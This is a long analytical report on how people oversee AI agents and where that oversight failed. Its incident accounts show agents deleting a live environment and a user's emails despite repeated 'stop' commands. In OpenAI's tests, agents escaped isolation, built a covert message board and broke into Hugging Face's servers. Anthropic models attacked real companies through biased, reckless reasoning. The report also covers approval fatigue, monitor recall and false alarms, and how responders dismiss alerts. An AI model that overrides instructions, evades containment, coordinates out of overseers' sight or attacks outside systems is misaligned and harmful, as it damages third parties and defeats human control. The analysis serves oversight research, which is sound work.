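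The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. In both, people gave an agent more access than it should have had. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but they only made the deletion possible. The deletion also required a bad choice of action. An engineer with the same role might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, and Amazon does not address that in its statement. "User error" is also a conclusion, like "human error" on a reporting form, and Amazon does not explain in the statement who set up the role or what they believed it allowed.

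Amazon responded to the incident by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, among other safeguards. This supports the claim that nobody had to review the change in December, though a company might also do this after an ordinary mistake with permissions.

Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells coding agents and the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS produced an internal report on the cause but never published it. It also mentions a company target for 80% of developers to use AI at least once a week. Huang's essay gives the target as 80% of each engineer's weekly work, which would put far more pressure on engineers. A once-a-week target hardly explains why anyone would let an agent act freely on a live system.

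The argument resumed in March, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It still described the cause as unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. The deletion could have been an honest correction of a draft. Either way, following bad advice from a tool is an oversight decision, and reviewers who only classify it as user error will not learn why the advice was convincing.

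### "STOP OPENCLAW"

Summer Yue works on alignment at Meta, studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a computer in her home, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". She posted the instruction online, and Willison (2026) preserved it.

The agent began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot shows Yue on her phone at 6:00 p.m. asking what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the computer and stopped them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails. Yue answered "Rookie mistake tbh" when asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made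 a rookie mistake.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believed that her instruction was lost during compaction. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, but it is consistent with the same arrangement having worked on a smaller inbox.

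She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks (Goldman, 2026), which was more care than most people would take, and its success there led her to extend its access. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so months more of the same testing would not have revealed the fault.

Yue could see what was going wrong and tried to intervene within minutes, but she couldn't stop the agent from where she was because her messages reached it as further instructions. She had also given it more access than the job required, since suggesting which emails to delete requires only permission to read them.

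Huang concludes from the three cases that users state a task in ordinary language, but software grants permission one operation at a time, and the harm lies in the overall outcome. A log could show 47 approvals, each reasonable, without showing what they would lead to together. He wants safeguards that compare the likely outcome with what the user meant to authorise.

That danger is real, but these are odd examples of it, because deleting a live database, a cloud environment or an inbox is alarming as a single operation. If the systems had required a person's confirmation before any large deletion, Lemkin, the AWS engineers and Yue would have been asked before the damage was done. The obvious remedy is therefore more approval requests, but the difficulty is their effect on people who receive many of them.

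### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and that answering so many leads to approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that most of the requests were probably routine, but thought such a high rate suggested many users were approving by reflex.

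The approval rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is stopping dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer reads every one and rejects the ten, plus 20 harmless ones to be safe. A careless reviewer rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careful reviewer has stopped every dangerous request and the careless one has most likely stopped none. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

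Anthropic's data on plans is better evidence than the headline figure. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the same users can push back. Some of the difference must be because people reject a plan when they want a different feature or a simpler design, whereas a request to run a single command gives them less to disagree with.

Many users also choose to receive fewer permission requests. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Turning them off might be reckless, or it might be sensible if the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer,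 said fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

The only way to measure fatigue directly is to plant dangerous requests and count how many of them people block. When Anthropic did this with paid testers, the testers blocked about 17% of the planted requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the harm goes beyond short-term fatigue. They summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and blame the way companies build and deploy agents.

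Mitchell and colleagues argue that people take shortcuts when supervising an agent because they are also trying to finish a piece of work, and the agent generates plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so they become habits.

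The user does less of the underlying work and so gradually loses the skills needed to recognise a bad step, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators in 1983. A beginner may never learn those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers may use people's approvals to improve the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and users will scrutinise those even less. The GPT-4o update shows that part of this loop can happen, since users' clicks rewarded agreeable answers. But OpenAI found no sign that its users were tired, only that they liked being agreed with.

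The slogan treats two effects as one, though the evidence for them differs. Fatigue within a session is fairly well supported, and rest may cure it. For the loss of skill over months, the paper relies mainly on self-reports, research on older kinds of automation, and studies of chatbot users, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. That loss also comes more from delegating the work than from supervising it. A developer who delegated all coding and never looked at the results would presumably lose skill even sooner.

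Experienced Claude Code users tend to interrupt the agent more often, which is some evidence on the other side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form with experience instead of disappearing. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. The distinction is fair, but learning when to interrupt still looks like adaptation.

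### What supervisors can see

Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, so the two works are not independent. But the report adds fieldwork and makes a more specific criticism. Passi and Singh argue that to intervene well, a person needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, observe what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies tend to supply the means of intervening, such as approval requests and pause buttons, and neglect the rest. When OpenAI launched an agent inside ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". Passi and Singh respond that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it.

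A computational biology laboratory was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and initially passed. The researchers, whose job was to evaluate agents, discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A busy user would have had little reason to review them, because the answer was plausible.

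Checking an agent's activity can also be a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Publishing more of an agent's internal activity therefore does not help much unless the developer also picks out the parts that matter. Passi and Singh want users to be able to click on part of a result to see which steps produced it. They also want organisations to give overseers the time and authority to stop an agent, so that overseers are not simply left as "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

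These arguments only partly fit the three agent cases. Nobody has shown that Lemkin, Yue or the AWS engineers were worn out by approval requests, and their main problem was control. Passi and Singh do offer an explanation for why Yue trusted the agent with her real inbox. They argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because it gives people so few reminders to pay attention.

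### Asking less often

Most critics of constant approval requests want people to be asked fewer, better-chosen questions, not removed altogether. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely and saving a person's attention for decisions that need judgement. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then submit all of it for review. They would add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that reveal when a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. They concede that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

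In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to show how sending a reviewer fewer requests could be safer. An automated guard scored 125 actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, its capacity. Each request beyond that lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would be 60% reliable by the 45th request and 20% reliable by the 65th.

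| Requests before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case the reviewer stopped more dangerous actions when given fewer actions to review. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about how people tire, and he calls for a study to measure the decline in real reviewers. The safest settings still sent the reviewer nearly two thirds of the actions or more, and they still let through many dangerous ones. Turan had deliberately filled the set with hard cases, and the guard was not good at sorting them.

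In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to requiring the user's approval. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

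That is the nearest thing to field evidence for asking users for approval less often, and it supports doing so. But the comparison comes from the vendor, the users chose their own settings, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, so the figures are not rates for ordinary use. In Anthropic's March tests, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which would include the change Kiro made.

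A fairer test would randomly assign reviewers to see either every request or only the riskiest, and plant the same dangerous actions among both groups' requests. Someone would first have to decide which requests are the riskiest. When Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in three roles, it labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Large deletions of live data should be among the easier requests to identify as risky. For an inbox like Yue's, the software would also have to store the rule outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it.

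## OpenAI's handling of early alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

Staff oversaw the tests by responding to alerts rather than approving each action, so approval fatigue does not explain this incident. Some of them saw warning signs more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates of the main decisions but seldom the reasons for them.

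| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | No action on record |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found a serious compromise of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
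| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | No alert on record while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

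### The May sighting and the June advice

In May, agents in separate training runs began leaving each other notes in a shared internal service, at first to ask for missing files. OpenAI does not say which team noticed this, whom the team told, or whether it could stop a run. The description "message board" dates from August, and someone who saw an agent write a single odd note in May might reasonably have thought it trivial.

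The internet access is harder to dismiss. OpenAI allowed some runs to use the internet and barred others, so anyone who recognised at the time that a barred run was online knew that the isolation had failed. The Stack wrote that the team "took no decisive action". That matches the published record, although somebody may have filed a report that nobody acted on.

The responders who handled the June alert traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using the message board and moving through the internal network. Some scanning is unsurprising in a hacking test, but these agents were supposed to work alone and inside their own test machines.

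The responders apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the previous evening and created two accounts there. The earliest date OpenAI gives for staff finding evidence of this is 5 July. Responders who knew that agents were meeting in the service had good reason to check its accounts in June, and the check would have taken little effort.

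How much power the on-call staff had is unclear. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, without saying whom they advised or who made the decision. They may also have lacked a quick or reliable way to stop the test, since OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests "quickly and conclusively".

### Repairing the service and restarting the tests

The shared service failed late on 4 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day. WIRED notes that OpenAI does not explain the delay. The responders had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and on 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw they had found.

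This was competent work on a security flaw, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. Responders had also saved the old service's storage, which presumably held the messages, but it is not clear whether anyone read them before the tests restarted.

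Before the restart, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that had been in training while the message board existed. That model later carried out most of the intrusion.

The test also gave agents a reason to look elsewhere for answers. Its creators thought some of the tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, and had a new message board that afternoon.

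The leaders had grounds for suspicion even if they knew nothing about the messages. They had cancelled the agents' credentials, so they presumably knew that the agents, which were taking a hacking test, had compromised the company running it. Two days was not long to find out why, and OpenAI does not say why the restart was hurried or who approved it.

In *What Happened*, written before the technical report, the blogger thezvi called letting the models continue an "utterly insane move". If the leaders did not know about the messages, as OpenAI now says, that partly excuses them individually but makes the organisation look worse.

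An earlier account raises doubts about what OpenAI knew at the time. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, wrote that the company discovered the messages in early July and then removed the agents' ability to post them. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect.

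WIRED quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The June responders did know, so he cannot have meant everyone at OpenAI. The statements are consistent if he and other leaders had not heard what their on-call staff had found. If Fortune's version is right, the restart was a much worse decision. Staff messages from that week would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not quoted any.

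### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not say who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day because it was concerned about its own data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked whether the attackers were the agents that had compromised an internal service earlier that month. Although the question looks obvious now, it was natural then to assume a human attacker, because the intrusion was, by OpenAI's account, the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

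Three days later, OpenAI's staff were investigating what looked like a separate problem on their own network when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but it had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the address of one of OpenAI's internal services had appeared in its investigation.

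The two companies made the connection by comparing what they had found. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone after 13 July, the alert that led to the comparison might not have come for some time.

OpenAI took longer to stop the tests and models than to make the link. It blocked new ExploitGym tests by 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. It found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

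### A gap between teams, or hindsight?

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have", which concedes that the response was wrong and not just that a different one was possible. OpenAI qualified both statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight".

The company's main explanation is that the signals did not clearly belong to any one team. It writes that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that OpenAI first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". A security team asks which flaw the agents used and how to close it, and the repairs in July dealt only with that flaw. An alignment team would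 also ask why the agents were looking for a flaw and whether training had rewarded them for doing so.

Another case suggests that the label affected how staff responded. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a different model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed, recognised an alignment problem, and paused access to the model while they studied it and built better evaluations.

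The gap between teams explains the July restart better than it explains the June advice. The June alert came from a cybersecurity tool, and unexpected movement through an internal network is a standard security warning that nobody needed alignment expertise to worry about. The leaders who had not heard about the message board were also in charge of incident response, so the information did not reach leadership or other teams. The warnings after Davis-Besse stalled in a similar way.

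One could argue that the June responders made a reasonable decision that looks bad only because of what followed. They were watching a hacking test, in which alarming behaviour is normal, and they believed the agents could not reach the outside world. At the time, no group of agents was known to have attacked another company. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts its earlier hacking tests had set off. If there had been 50, all harmless, the decision to let this run continue would be easier to defend.

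The responders' belief that the agents were contained was already false, and a colleague could have told them so. They had also found agents doing two things the test did not require. Stopping the test would have done little harm because it could be run again.

OpenAI's later losses give a rough idea of the stakes. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Suppose a one-day stop in June would have prevented that pause and delayed work as much as one day of it did, which surely overstates the delay from stopping one test. The stop would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such a loss was above 1 in 14, or about 7%, without counting any harm to Hugging Face. But the responders could not have known how large the loss would be, and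 OpenAI also attributed the pause to its models' growing capabilities.

Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI stopped them in July, and the intrusion still followed because OpenAI restarted them without understanding what had happened. A June stop would have helped mainly by giving people time to read the messages and talk to the team that had seen the internet access in May.

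On the published evidence, the on-call staff's clearest mistake was not passing on what they had found, which was strange enough to report. Their judgement that the test could continue is arguable. They may also have reported the finding, only for someone else to ignore it. The restart is harder to defend, because by then the tests had already been stopped and the company had proof of a serious compromise.

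### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. The system examines both a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests and does not explain why.

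The claim is plausible because the agents' written reasoning was often explicit. One agent described what the group was doing to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". A monitor could flag that with little special preparation.

The claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, though, because OpenAI may have tested it on the same incident it used to improve it. While investigating, the company improved the monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it detects, for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. OpenAI does not make clear whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, a good result was likely. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood in June, or try the new one on incidents its developers had not studied.

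OpenAI also does not give a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught this incident too. The company's review covered millions of runs, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms per million runs. Staff who receive that many alerts soon stop reading them closely.

A page 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud service. At 08:30 UTC on 9 July, agents broke into an application that the customer was running on Modal. About 44 hours later, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By then they had been able to reach the internet for just over three days. OpenAI does not define the "initial relevant activity" that the monitor would have caught, though the company may just be stating its claim cautiously.

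Detection was only part of the problem, because a tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and they let the test continue. An earlier page in July would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the staff in June.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

OpenAI's new rules for responders are meant to change that decision. When a monitor flags worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

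eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the halt as immediate once the half hour is up. OpenAI's own wording leaves it to the responders. The company is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and its long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. People would then mostly decide about restarts.

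In June, the test continued because nobody made a convincing case for stopping it, whereas under the new rule a test stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is half an hour after an alert. Responders also no longer have to defend a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

The rule might have changed the June decision, depending on what "false positive" means. The June alert correctly reported that agents were scanning the network. If a false positive is an alert about something that did not happen, the responders could not have dismissed this one and would have had to pause the test. If the term also covers real activity that seems harmless, they could have given the same advice within the half hour. The rule applies to OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, but a cybersecurity tool raised the June alert, so OpenAI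 would need to make sure that such tools trigger the same response.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents inside OpenAI's network began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If they had paused everything suspicious within half an hour of the alert, they would have acted about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. This assumes that they could have told which tests to pause, but OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

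Even an hour, with 30 minutes for the notice and 30 for the decision, can be too slow. On 11 July, credentials from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. But the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, so a pause after an hour would have prevented most of this larger damage.

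Round-the-clock paging may matter as much as the time limit, because agents keep working on weekends, when fewer people do. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 July was the Sunday of a US holiday weekend. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and the final alert came on a Sunday. This pattern could be chance, and OpenAI does not discuss weekend staffing.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Either category would have covered the May sighting. The company has promised to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In August this was still a plan, and OpenAI had not published who would hold those rights.

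The right to approve a restart deserves the most attention. A 30-minute rule stops a test while people still know little, so the decision to restart it is the one that needs solid evidence. OpenAI has set no public standard for what staff must establish before they resume a test. A standard that required only fixing the known flaw would have allowed the July restart.

### The price of false alarms

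A rule that favours stopping will cause needless stops. In the worked example at the start, stopping was worthwhile when the chance of harm was above 0.4%. On those figures, the 30-minute rule would break even at 249 false alarms for each real emergency. If each pause cost ten times as much, it would break even at 24.

OpenAI can therefore tolerate many more false alarms if it can pause tests without losing much work. Freezing a test and resuming it later loses an hour or two, whereas ending it may lose days of computing. OpenAI's new tools for halting particular kinds of test should help, because responders will not have to shut down unrelated work.

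The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, will absorb the cost of the monitoring instead of charging customers for it. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

False alarms could also weaken the rule without anyone appearing to abandon it. Managers at an AI company might respond to repeated needless pauses by raising the threshold for a severe alert, much as Uber's engineers delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms. Tired responders might get used to marking alerts as false positives in the 29th minute to prevent a pause.

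OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how many severe alerts its staff receive, how many lead to a pause, and how often a dismissed alert later proves real. It could also plant test alerts, as Anthropic planted dangerous requests among those its paid testers were asked to approve. Without such figures, a long period without pauses could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that responders have become too quick to dismiss alerts.

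### Objections to the report

Critics mostly object to what the technical report leaves out. WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the message board had not told the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight and said OpenAI was still working on its response process. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked why OpenAI was not already monitoring the tests if it had signs that agents were attacking an internal service. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on coding work, but that does not explain why no one extended the monitoring after the June alert.

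Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares OpenAI's report, which is almost entirely prose, with Hugging Face's account, which includes specific evidence from its systems. She also notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. Those instructions were a human decision too, and without them readers cannot tell how clearly anyone told the agents what was off limits.

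In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. They object more strongly to the company's control over the inquiry. OpenAI chose the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour and decided what they could see. The company remained responsible for explaining its own staff's decisions.

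OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the May sighting and the June advice, since both are embarrassing, but it still has not explained them. On 21 July the company promised a technical report, which it published five weeks later. That report gave no date for finishing the separate review of how staff respond to alignment incidents.

OpenAI's next major update, on 25 September, covered other actions by agents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties and found 53 cases in which agents posted user-provided images to hosting sites at unlisted addresses. Staff were reviewing past runs month by month, working back from the intrusion. The review could reveal more signals that people missed, but the article mentions no explanation of the June advice.

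European law may not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to general-purpose models once they are on the market, and the main model in the intrusion never was. The duty might still apply because of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which played a smaller part, though the company was testing it with fewer safeguards than customers get.

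Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would include the missing instructions but not the on-call staff's discussion on 27 June, which state officials are better placed to obtain. Attorneys general from 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

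## What Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found when they looked back, July to October 2026

At Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, most of the trouble came from assumptions that nobody had rechecked, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide in June how to respond to an alert. Anthropic's staff assumed that certain hacking tests had no internet connection. AISI's staff knew their tests had one but relied on an old judgement that the risk was acceptable. Models went on to attack real organisations and people.

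Logs don't record assumptions, so a reviewer has no decision point to reconstruct. The reviewer has to ask who could have rechecked the assumption and what might have prompted them to do so.

### The connection nobody tested

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, staff found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and Anthropic dated the earliest to April. In one case the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another it published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting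 site removed it.

Staff started the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. They had identified the three incidents by Friday and told the affected organisations on Monday. The two organisations they could reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. The model had an open internet connection, although Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic writes that neither company knew the connection was open.

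Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". These could be different failures, because a misconfiguration is a setting that somebody got wrong, while in a misunderstanding each company may have set things up as it intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) supports the misunderstanding explanation. It cites a source who said that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. OpenAI had also used Irregular, and its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with a fictional company in the test. Since two of Irregular's customers had the same problem, Irregular's arrangements with them are a more likely cause than one employee's carelessness.

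Anthropic says either side could have validated every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. The first check would have been the easiest, because trying to open a public web page from inside the environment would have shown within seconds whether it could reach the internet. Each company could easily have assumed that the other had done this, much like the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case.

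Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but the effort did not cover tests, especially those that outside companies ran. OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. Hacking tests probably looked safe to both companies because everything inside them was supposed to be fictional.

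Anthropic wrote in July that, in keeping with blameless review, it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular and let the repairs start without an argument over fault. It also means readers don't learn who decided on the internet access, what each company told the other, or whether anyone asked, so outsiders can't judge whether the assumption was reasonable.

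Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Under these rules, tests have no internet access by default, and staff verify this before each one. Staff also confirm that the task can be solved, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond its permitted limits and alerts a person. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

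### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they mostly described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. A model that attacks a company it believes is fake is only doing its task. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

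By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its later assessment describes the models' conduct as showing biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm). Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

The case that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software. Staff showed fresh copies of the same model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as simulated for 72% of its actions and did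 not address the question for the rest.

This is close to Reason's substitution test, with the rare advantage that the substitutes have identical training. But the comparison is uneven, because the copies were answering a direct question and Anthropic had not given them the earlier, false instruction that there was no internet. That instruction must account for part of the gap.

A second experiment's results are harder to dismiss. Staff changed the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points in the original record. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share of replays whose reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, better evidence should have made it less frequent. Only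 an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and found weak signs that its stated confidence did not match its internal state. The company treats those results as inconclusive, which seems right. The case for the new explanation does not depend on them.

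Staff inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An overseer who states the limits once, sees the agent comply and stops watching may have much less control than it appears. Summer Yue thought her instruction to OpenClaw failed for a different reason, but she too was relying on an instruction the agent had received some time earlier.

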